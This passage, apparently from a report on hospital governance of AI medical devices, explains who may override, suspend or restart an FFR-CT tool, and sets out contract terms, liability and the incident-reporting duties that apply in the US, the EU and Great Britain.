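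Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in the original assessment are exempt. This exemption is the closest EU equivalent to a PCCP. A planned retraining might therefore be exempt under the Act but still be a significant change for an older device. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the manufacturer's duties under the Act, which is another reason to leave retraining to the manufacturer.

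Ardic and Dinc expect friction between the two laws, because their documentation requirements overlap and the division of responsibility between manufacturers and hospitals may be unclear. They describe the UK's approach as a reform programme, led by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), that emphasises proportionate regulation and learning from devices in use. The programme calls for traceable updates, local checks and escalation when something goes wrong. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published guiding principles for PCCPs, but these are not law.

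N93 does not settle the differences. IMDRF states that the draft is neither regulation nor guidance and does not interpret any country's law. The draft treats PCCPs as an option where a national regulator offers them. It is addressed to manufacturers, who are legally responsible for monitoring their devices, although it acknowledges that they may depend on hospitals for much of the data.

The US FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, first published in January 2025, is still a draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as only a second-tier priority, behind separate draft guidance on PCCPs for medical devices in general. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the lifecycle guidance is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Until then, a hospital that wants advance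 notice of updates, the right to postpone them and access to earlier versions will have to negotiate for these in its contract.

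## Who may stop the tool and who answers for it

FFR-CT can be wrong about one patient, unreliable on one scanner or faulty at every site that runs the same version. Different people notice each problem, and stopping the tool has different consequences in each case. A hospital therefore has to decide who may override one result, who may suspend the tool in one unit, who may suspend it across the organisation, and who may return it to use.

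### Who could hold each power

| Power | Holder for FFR-CT (illustration) | Nights and absences | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one result | Treating clinician | Whoever is treating the patient | Before acting on the result |
| Suspend in one unit | Cardiologist or radiologist on duty | The same, because someone is always on duty | Immediately |
| Suspend across the organisation | Clinical safety lead | A named deputy, then the executive on call | One hour after a unit suspends the tool |
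| Return to use | Chair of the oversight committee | A named deputy chair, in working hours only | Five working days after the test results arrive |

An override protects one patient but leaves the tool running for the next. The clinician should record the reason, because several overrides in a week may be the first sign of a wider fault.

The cardiologist or radiologist on duty can suspend FFR-CT in their own unit without asking anyone. If the software version or the data feed might have caused the problem, other sites probably have it too. The clinical safety lead, a clinician who oversees the safety of the hospital's software, then has an hour to decide whether to stop the tool at those sites.

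Stopping the tool should be easy. Suppose each of three clinicians has a 50% chance of recognising a serious fault and acting on it, independently of the others. The chance of a suspension is about 88% (1 − 0.5³) if any one of them can suspend the tool, but only about 13% if all three have to agree. Letting any one of them suspend it will also cause more needless suspensions, which the hospital should review without punishing anyone who acted in good faith.

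The radiologist on duty needs training on the triggers and a way to switch the software off that does not depend on a password held by a weekday administrator. Being named on a list does not by itself provide the understanding and control that Gaube and colleagues consider necessary.

### Who decides on a restart

People who benefit from restarting a suspended tool should give evidence but not decide alone whether to restart it. The head of cardiac imaging knows FFR-CT best, but her department does the extra work while it is off. The executive who approved the purchase may want to justify it, and a manufacturer that charges for each analysis loses income every day the tool is off. These interests can make even honest people favour restarting it.

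Suppose a reviewer from the department and one from outside would each wrongly approve a faulty tool 20% of the time. If both must approve a restart and they judge independently, the chance of restarting a faulty tool falls to 4%. The chance stays close to 20% if the outside reviewer reads only the department's summary, so that reviewer needs to see the results for each case.

An outsider can also be too cautious. A safety lead who would take the blame for a mistaken restart, but not for extra angiograms during a long suspension, has a reason to keep asking for more data. The committee can limit this by setting the restart test in advance, such as no more than 5 errors in 25 newly checked positives, and by meeting soon after the results arrive.

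### A responsibility chart for FFR-CT

A RACI chart lists tasks in rows and people in columns. Responsible people (R) do the work. Each task has exactly one accountable person (A), who makes the final decision, answers for it, and may also do the work. Consulted people (C) give their views before the decision, and informed people (I) hear about it afterwards.

Ardic and Dinc recommend a chart of this type for cardiovascular AI because, in practice, no one takes responsibility for a task assigned to everyone. This version for FFR-CT is an illustration that no hospital has tested.

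| Task | Treating or duty clinician | Head of cardiac imaging | Clinical safety lead | Data team | IT | Oversight committee | Executive | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override one result | A, R | I | – | I | – | – | – | – |
| Compare results with wire readings each month | – | C | A | R | C | I | – | – |
| Review recent cases after an alarm | C | A, R | I | R | C | I | – | C |
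| Suspend in one unit | A, R | I | I | I | R | I | I | I |
| Suspend across the organisation | C | C | A, R | C | R | I | I | I |
| Find patients whose results may be wrong | R | C | A | R | R | I | I | C |
| Correct a fault in the software | – | C | C | C | C | I | I | A, R |
| Approve an update | C | C | C | R | R | A | I | C |
| Return to use | C | C | R | R | R | A | I | C |
| Pay for monitoring and night cover | – | C | C | C | C | C | A, R | – |

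The chair is accountable on the committee's behalf, because members of a group can each assume that somebody else has dealt with a problem. The safety lead is accountable for the monthly comparison so that the imaging department does not assess its own work. The manufacturer is accountable for correcting its software but has no vote on whether the hospital uses it.

### A Saturday-night alarm

A result on the wrong patient's record requires immediate suspension of the tool. For example, an emergency doctor might open a patient's FFR-CT report at 10 p.m. on a Saturday and see that the images date from Tuesday. If the patient's first scan was that evening, the report belongs to someone else.

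The doctor overrides the result and telephones the radiologist on duty, who suspends the tool at 10:10. The IT worker on call has to block both new reports and those already in the system, and needs written instructions and the right access to do so. The safety lead is on holiday, so her deputy has until 11:10 to decide what to do at the organisation's other sites.

A second patient may now have the wrong report or none at all. At 400 patients a year, the hospital has about eight results from the past week to check. It should start with anyone due for catheterisation on Sunday or Monday. The manufacturer could say whether the mix-up happened on its servers, but its support line may be closed until Monday.

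The exercise exposes a gap in the chart. Clinicians are responsible for finding affected patients, but the doctor who treated the Tuesday patient is off duty, and nobody else is assigned to phone that patient. He may be at home, falsely reassured. The hospital could assign the call to the cardiologist on duty and then run the exercise again with different people.

Many alarms don't need an immediate response. If the cumulative sum chart reaches 15 points on Saturday night, the response is a review within 10 working days, and only about two more patients will have FFR-CT before Monday morning. Reading-list software that handles 60,000 scans a year would process about 250 in the same 36 hours, so it may need night cover more urgently than the FFR-CT tool, despite its lower risk rating.

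### Settling authority before the tool arrives

Marcus Schabacker, president and chief executive of ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, thinks hospitals should settle who has authority over a tool before they introduce it. He spoke at a conference in Las Vegas on 18 November 2026, and Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) quotes his question for health systems: "Who has the authority?" The article explains that this means who is responsible for overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit and deciding that it is safe to bring back. It suggests that drills and incident reviews can test the arrangement.

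Schabacker also doubts that nominal human review gives much protection. He gives the example of a clinician looking at an X-ray that AI has helped to interpret. A rule can require the clinician to look, but the hospital can't tell from a brief glance how often reviewers catch serious errors. As Health Data Management explains, the hospital has to know what the reviewer should check and how it will audit that check.

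For FFR-CT, the hospital could show cardiologists 20 stored analyses in which the software traced a vessel wrongly, mixed with correct ones. If they catch nine of the 20 errors, their true detection rate is probably between 23% and 68%. Even 68% is well below the roughly 90% needed to lower the tool's probability rating by a full level. The experiment would involve no live patients, but cardiologists who know they are taking part may look harder than usual.

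Schabacker's advice is sensible, but it comes from a conference talk rather than a trial. He also told buyers to seek independent assessments where possible, which is a service ECRI sells. ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, but he didn't give a timetable or name the participating hospitals.

The handbook chapter *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026) gives similar advice about permanent withdrawal. It recommends setting criteria at deployment for taking a tool offline, before a problem has become too large to deny. A limit is easier to agree on when nobody depends on the tool yet.

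### Formal models

The NHS in England has had a formal role of this kind, the clinical safety officer, for years. Under the 2018 version of DCB0160, the NHS standard for deploying and using health IT, a health organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. NHS England has since been reviewing both standards, so a hospital should confirm which version is in force.

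The organisation also keeps a hazard log, a running record of what could go wrong and what it has done about it. An FFR-CT entry might describe a report filed under the wrong patient, the likely cause (a mismatched identification number), the possible harm, the existing safeguard and the remaining risk. After the Saturday-night fault, the officer would reopen that entry and reassess the safeguard. With the log, somebody is responsible for known hazards, but the hospital must still write down whether the officer can suspend a tool.

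In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements include governance, local monitoring, assessment of risk and bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary, and each hospital chooses its own numerical limits.

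Duke University's health system reports that its oversight committee registers clinical prediction models and reviews them at set points, including after a silent trial and before general use. In 2022, it reported that the committee was managing 52 models. This shows that one large academic centre can keep an inventory and apply the same steps to many tools, but it does not show whether patients came to less harm. The University of Michigan provides better evidence that such a committee can stop a tool, since its committee switched off a sepsis model in 2020.

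### What hospitals report doing

Only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after deployment in 2024, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital IT.

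In the survey, hospitals reported what share of their predictive models had undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" with local data. Among hospitals that used such models, 58.1% answered "all" or "most", and roughly another 20% monitored some or a few. About three-quarters of hospitals used these models, so around 44% of all US hospitals monitored most or all of them. Many of the rest had no models to monitor.

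Conteh and colleagues add that most of the hospitals that did monitor lacked continuous drift detection. The survey's evaluation questions cannot support that claim because they covered accuracy, bias and monitoring in general but not drift detection.

A second analysis of the same 2024 survey gives a lower figure. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 53.3% of 1,752 hospitals with predictive models monitored most or all of them. The analysis also included hospitals whose models ran outside the electronic record, which may explain part of the difference. It found that 32.6% of hospitals did not check most of their models for accuracy, for bias or after deployment.

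Both percentages depend on what the respondent, usually a senior IT manager, counted as monitoring. A hospital that glanced at a dashboard once a year could give the same answer as one that compared results with confirmed diagnoses every month. Only about half of hospitals responded, although both analyses weighted the results to account for differences between hospitals that replied and those that didn't.

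The figures are also weak evidence about tools like FFR-CT, because the 2024 survey mainly concerned models that predict events such as deterioration or readmission. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that, in the 2025 survey, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images, and 73% of those relied solely on tools from outside their electronic-record supplier. A hospital that monitors every model in its records system might therefore still leave its imaging tools unmonitored.

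In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals that used models named more than one group or person as accountable for evaluating them, and 66% named a dedicated committee. The survey did not cover who could switch a model off.

### What to put in the contract

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Schabacker told buyers that "There can't be any black boxes" and compared the disclosure he wants from suppliers to a nutrition label. Disclosure helps a hospital choose a tool, but the hospital also needs enforceable contract terms to control the tool afterwards. The minimum terms below are illustrations.

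| Term | Why the hospital needs it | Possible minimum for FFR-CT |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | To run the site acceptance test and plan a staged release | 60 days, with an exception for urgent security fixes |
| Access to logs | To find every patient affected by a fault | Version, settings, source scan and result for each patient, within 24 hours |
| Return to an earlier version | To roll back a faulty update | 12 months after each update |
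| Freedom to suspend | To stop without a financial penalty | No minimum-use fee during a suspension |
| Support outside working hours | To trace a fault at night | A qualified person returns the call within an hour |

The rollback period should match how long the hospital takes to detect a fault, which was five to ten months in the earlier FFR-CT examples. If a contract kept the old version available for only 90 days, that version would usually be gone before the hospital found the problem.

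Manufacturers reasonably object to keeping old versions, because each version costs money to maintain and may contain security weaknesses. As a compromise, the manufacturer can keep only the previous version, with security fixes, and give the hospital stored results from both versions on the same scans. If a security flaw makes the old version unsafe, the hospital has to fall back on stress scans or standard care.

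Logs should record more than the version number. Ardic and Dinc want traceability to include the configuration, the model's lineage and the systems it depends on. These records would also show a change to the operating threshold.

### Who may be liable

Being marked A (accountable) in a responsibility chart does not determine who pays compensation. Suppose FFR-CT gives a patient a ratio of 0.84 when a pressure wire would have measured 0.76. The cardiologist sends the patient home despite his worsening chest pain, and the patient has a heart attack. His lawyers could bring claims against three parties.

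The cardiologist may be liable for negligence if a reasonably careful doctor would have investigated the symptoms. It is unclear how courts will judge a doctor who followed a widely used tool that was wrong, or who overrode one that was right. Because FFR-CT is approved only as one input to the clinician's judgement, having followed the software is a weak defence.

The hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures, such as ignoring an alarm or leaving a known fault uncorrected. Monitoring logs can help the hospital's case if they show a prompt response, or the patient's if they show three months of unanswered alarms. A hospital's lawyers might therefore see a risk in keeping records, but choosing not to monitor a dangerous tool could also look negligent.

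The manufacturer may be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state-law claims about devices approved through the FDA's most demanding route. Its earlier decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) allowed such claims about a device cleared through 510(k), the route that most AI devices take. Courts have been less consistent about whether standalone software counts as a product.

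The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by updates under its control. Patients still have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but courts can presume some of these when the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain.

Causation will often be the hardest thing to prove. The patient in the example might have had the heart attack anyway, and the doctor, hospital and manufacturer can each blame the others. Contracts can shift the cost between them, for instance by requiring the hospital to compensate the manufacturer for claims arising from clinical use. A hospital should refuse to take on losses from software faults it cannot see or correct.

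### Hospitals that cannot staff this

A small hospital may have no data team, no spare cardiologist and only three IT staff. Ardic and Dinc acknowledge that strict monitoring burdens such hospitals disproportionately. If the demands are too heavy, hospitals may avoid structured checks altogether, which would make patients less safe. In the 2024 survey, 38% of independent hospitals with predictive models monitored most or all of them, compared with 62% of hospitals in larger systems.

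Limited resources are a stronger objection to monitoring a tool than to assigning authority over it. A small hospital may not have the staff and data to compare hundreds of results with pressure-wire readings, but writing down that the doctor on duty may suspend the tool and keeping a list of deputies take almost no work.

Hospitals can share some of the staff they need. If a safety lead can be on call one week in six, continuous cover requires six trained people. Ten hospitals with separate rotas would need 60, but they could share six if few faults happened at once. The hospitals would have to agree in writing that a safety lead employed elsewhere can suspend their tools. The doctor on duty at each site would keep the power to stop the tool locally, because an outsider on the telephone may not know enough to act in time.

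Hospitals with few cases can detect a fall in performance sooner by pooling their results. At the same rate of follow-up, a hospital that tests 80 patients a year with FFR-CT would collect about 21 checked results in that time. The chart with the 15-point limit would then take more than two years on average to detect a fall in PPV to 0.70. Five such hospitals pooling their results would detect it in about five months if the cause was a software version they shared. Each site would still have to test its own scanner after a change, because pooled results can hide a local fault.

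Some hospitals should decline the riskiest tools. If a hospital performs ten navigated sinus operations a year, has no engineer to test the system after a failure and has no surgeon willing to finish without the display, referring those patients elsewhere is probably safer, although they travel further and may wait longer. The hospital could still use reading-list software, whose results its radiologists confirm within hours, and it could offer FFR-CT if a larger centre agreed to run the checks and answer calls at night.

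## Legal duties to suspend use and report problems

A hospital may suspend FFR-CT whenever its own rules require it, but it has to report problems externally in far fewer situations. In the United States, those situations involve a death or a serious injury. If the software's PPV falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the hospital in the earlier examples sends about nine extra patients for a needless catheterisation in ten months. If 1 catheterisation in 200 causes a serious injury (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of those nine patients is seriously injured is about 4% (1 − 0.995^9). A decline that ought to worry the hospital will therefore usually not cause an injury that it has to report.

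Reporting rules work this way partly because a change in patients alone can lower a device's positive predictive value (PPV). The device is then still performing as its manufacturer promised, and a regulator can do little with the report.

### Who has to report what

The table summarizes the main rules. 21 CFR Part 803 is the US regulation on medical device reporting, and MDR is the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. The EU's AI Act calls the manufacturer a "provider" and the hospital a "deployer".

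| Rule | Who reports | What event counts | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 21 CFR Part 803 | Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| US, 21 CFR Part 803 | Hospital | A serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days, plus a yearly summary to FDA |
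| US, 21 CFR Part 803 | Manufacturer | Such a death or injury, or a malfunction likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if the public needs urgent protection |
| EU, MDR Article 87 | Manufacturer | A serious incident, including one that might have led to death or a serious decline in health | National device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
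| EU, MDR Article 88 | Manufacturer | A statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side effects that could upset the balance of benefit and risk | National device authorities | No fixed number of days |
| EU, AI Act Article 26 | Hospital | Use according to the instructions may present a risk, or a serious incident has occurred | The manufacturer and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay for a risk, with suspension of use; immediately for a serious incident |
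| EU, AI Act Article 73 | Manufacturer | A serious incident; for medical devices, only a breach of fundamental-rights law | National authority | 15 days in most cases |
| Great Britain, post-market rules in force since 16 June 2025 | Manufacturer | A serious incident, defined much as in the EU | MHRA | 15, 10 or 2 days, as under MDR Article 87 |

US hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although they can. Manufacturers may have to report it, but they often have no way of knowing about it unless the hospital tells them.

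The EU and British definitions are wider, because an event that might have caused serious harm can count. An "incident" under the MDR also includes a deterioration in a device's performance. But the duty to report falls on the manufacturer. Under the MDR, member states need only encourage health professionals to report, though some, including Germany and France, require them to. British hospital staff can report through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but the 2025 rules don't require them to.

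Article 26 is the only rule in the table that requires a hospital to suspend a tool. The Act uses the definition of risk from EU product law, which is a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. That definition sets no numerical threshold, so the hospital's own tolerances would probably be its best evidence of what it considered acceptable.

### Which AI Act duties apply now

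*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's starting dates in July 2026 and postponed the part that contains Article 26. That part now applies from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, which include medical devices according to the law firm CMS. EU hospitals therefore have no duty under Article 26 yet to monitor FFR-CT, suspend it or notify anyone. Article 4 already requires them to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

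The date for Article 73 is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing it, and Steptoe, another law firm, notes that duties the Omnibus doesn't address keep their original dates. Formally, then, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that Article 6(1), which makes the AI in a medical device high-risk, has moved to 2 August 2028. The most natural reading is that a manufacturer has nothing to report under Article 73 for a medical device until then, though the Omnibus does not state this outright.

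Article 6(1) will apply from August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, it classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. Device law requires that assessment for devices in Class IIa and above, so FFR-CT, sinus navigation and reading-list software would probably all be high-risk.

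Older products may stay outside the Act for longer, because once a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the postponed date, later units of the same model are also exempt unless the design changes significantly. A retrained version of FFR-CT might be a significant change, and installing it could trigger the hospital's Article 26 duties. When the hospital reviews an update, it should ask the manufacturer whether the change is significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and some public hospitals may count as public authorities.

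The AI Act overlaps with device law, so medical device manufacturers report under the Act only when fundamental rights are infringed, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Physical injuries go through device vigilance, the MDR's system for reporting and investigating device problems. The Omnibus also gives the European Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already offers equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching AI Act requirement. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it does not affect the hospital's duties in Article 26.

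According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by making the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices. If the EU adopts it, Article 26 may never apply directly to FFR-CT. Monitoring is worthwhile either way, and Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, already advises healthcare organisations to record misuse, errors and differences between a model's predictions and patients' outcomes.

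### One patient with an arterial injury

In this invented case, only 35 of the last 50 checked FFR-CT positives were correct, a PPV of 0.70. The software gives a patient a ratio of 0.76, and her cardiologist sends her for catheterisation. The pressure wire reads 0.87, so the narrowing does not restrict flow. The catheter tears an artery in her groin, which a surgeon has to repair.

**United States.** An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The repair probably meets the last condition. Whether the software "contributed" is less certain, because the catheter caused the tear and a cardiologist chose to use it. But the patient would not have been in the catheter laboratory without the false positive, and the regulation covers devices that may have been a factor. The cautious course is to report the event to the makers of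 both the catheter and the software within 10 work days. The software's manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to FDA, unless someone qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that the software played no part.

Without the torn artery, the hospital would have no duty to report the fall in PPV. The manufacturer would have to report it only if it knew about the fall and considered it a malfunction that could seriously injure someone if it happened again. The hospital's results would not be enough to decide whether it was such a malfunction. With 35 correct out of 50, the true PPV could reasonably be anywhere from 55% to 82%, so the software may be no worse than before.

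**European Union.** The manufacturer first has to decide whether there was an incident. About one positive in five is wrong when FFR-CT works normally, so a single false positive may be an expected error and not a deterioration in performance. The 15 bad results out of 50 make deterioration more plausible. If the manufacturer accepts that performance has deteriorated, the case probably counts as a serious incident, because the definition includes indirect harm. Torn arteries are a well-known complication of catheterisation, which suggests a reporting deadline of 15 days. But the manufacturer of a program that only analyses scans may not have anticipated a tear, which would shorten the deadline to 10 days.

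The fall in PPV could also lead to a trend report under Article 88, though one hospital will seldom cause one. If the manufacturer had 5,000 checked positives from all its customers, it would expect about 1,000 errors, with a typical chance variation of about 28, so this hospital's five extra errors would not stand out. The manufacturer would see the problem only if hospitals sent it their wire readings and it broke the results down by hospital or scanner.

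The AI Act adds no duties in this case today. After August 2028, if the hospital uses a version of the software that the Act covers, it would have to tell the manufacturer about a serious incident "immediately". Under the Commission's draft guidance, that means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing. It is unclear how far this duty applies to an injury that the manufacturer reports only under device law.

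The duty to suspend would be harder to apply. Under the illustrative response levels described earlier, a PPV of 0.70 requires a second check on every positive result, not suspension. Article 26 mentions suspension and no milder measure. The hospital could argue that the duty doesn't arise because the second check makes the risk acceptable again, but it can't be sure that an authority would agree, so it should record its reasoning at the time.

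Article 73 would matter only if the case involved fundamental rights. For example, if the software had become less accurate only in women, the manufacturer might have to consider whether this was unlawful discrimination.

In Great Britain, the manufacturer reports to the MHRA, with the same doubts about whether the event is reportable and whether the deadline is 10 or 15 days. The hospital's staff can also send a Yellow Card report themselves, and they have good reason to, because they know about the 50 results and the manufacturer may not.

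In all three places, the hospital should save the scan, the result, the settings and the software version before anyone rolls the software back. Both EU laws require a manufacturer to inform the authorities before altering a product in ways that could hamper a later investigation. A hospital can still switch the software off to protect its next patient, and doing so destroys no evidence if the logs are safe.

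### Why reports cannot give an error rate

The number of reports about a tool depends on how often people use it, how often it causes harm and what share of that harm people report. Usually only the number of reports is known. Suppose a regulator has received 20 reports about a product. If hospitals reported between 1% and 20% of harmful errors, there were between 100 and 2,000 such errors. If surgeons used the product between 10,000 and 100,000 times, the harmful error rate was between 0.1% and 20%. Not knowing the number of uses is also one reason nobody could tell from the TruDi reports whether the system became more dangerous after its maker added AI.

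Staff under-report problems partly because they are busy and some worry about blame. They may also never think of the scan that led to a catheterisation, because a torn artery looks like an ordinary complication of the procedure. A patient with a missed narrowing may have a heart attack a year later and go to a different hospital, where nobody has seen the FFR-CT result.

Staff may also not know that AI was involved. FFR-CT can reach a cardiologist as one number in a radiology report, and a surgeon may use a navigation system for years without knowing that an update added machine learning. Their incident reports will describe a wrong number or a misplaced mark, so a search for "AI" will miss them. A hospital can reduce this problem by listing its AI tools, with version numbers, on its own incident form.

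Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, and that no widely adopted system collects near misses involving AI. They also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. If one faulty version of FFR-CT misreads scans at 30 hospitals, a database could record one incident or 30, and that choice would affect comparisons between products.

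Reports still help find problems that nobody thought to measure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Hospital software is very different, but the result is a reason to keep asking staff what they have noticed. One detailed report of a result filed in the wrong patient's record can prompt every other customer to check for the same fault.

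### ECRI's network and its FDA contract

The nonprofit ECRI already ran a network for reporting problems with medical devices. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reported in August that ECRI had opened the network to AI errors. By November it had begun to receive reports of them, ECRI's chief executive, Schabacker, told the Las Vegas conference. US hospitals could use the network to report near misses and unexplained falls in performance, which they are not required to report to anyone. A report to ECRI does not replace one that Part 803 requires.

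The FDA contract could help with the missing count of uses. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build a framework for measuring how AI devices perform over time where clinicians use them. These details come from Schabacker, not FDA, and he did not give the contract's value.

If the participating hospitals recorded every use of a tool and its confirmed results, they could calculate error rates that incident reports can't provide. They could also detect rarer harms by pooling their cases. For FFR-CT, each hospital would have to log every patient tested, the software version and any pressure-wire reading, and offer a second test to some patients with negative results.
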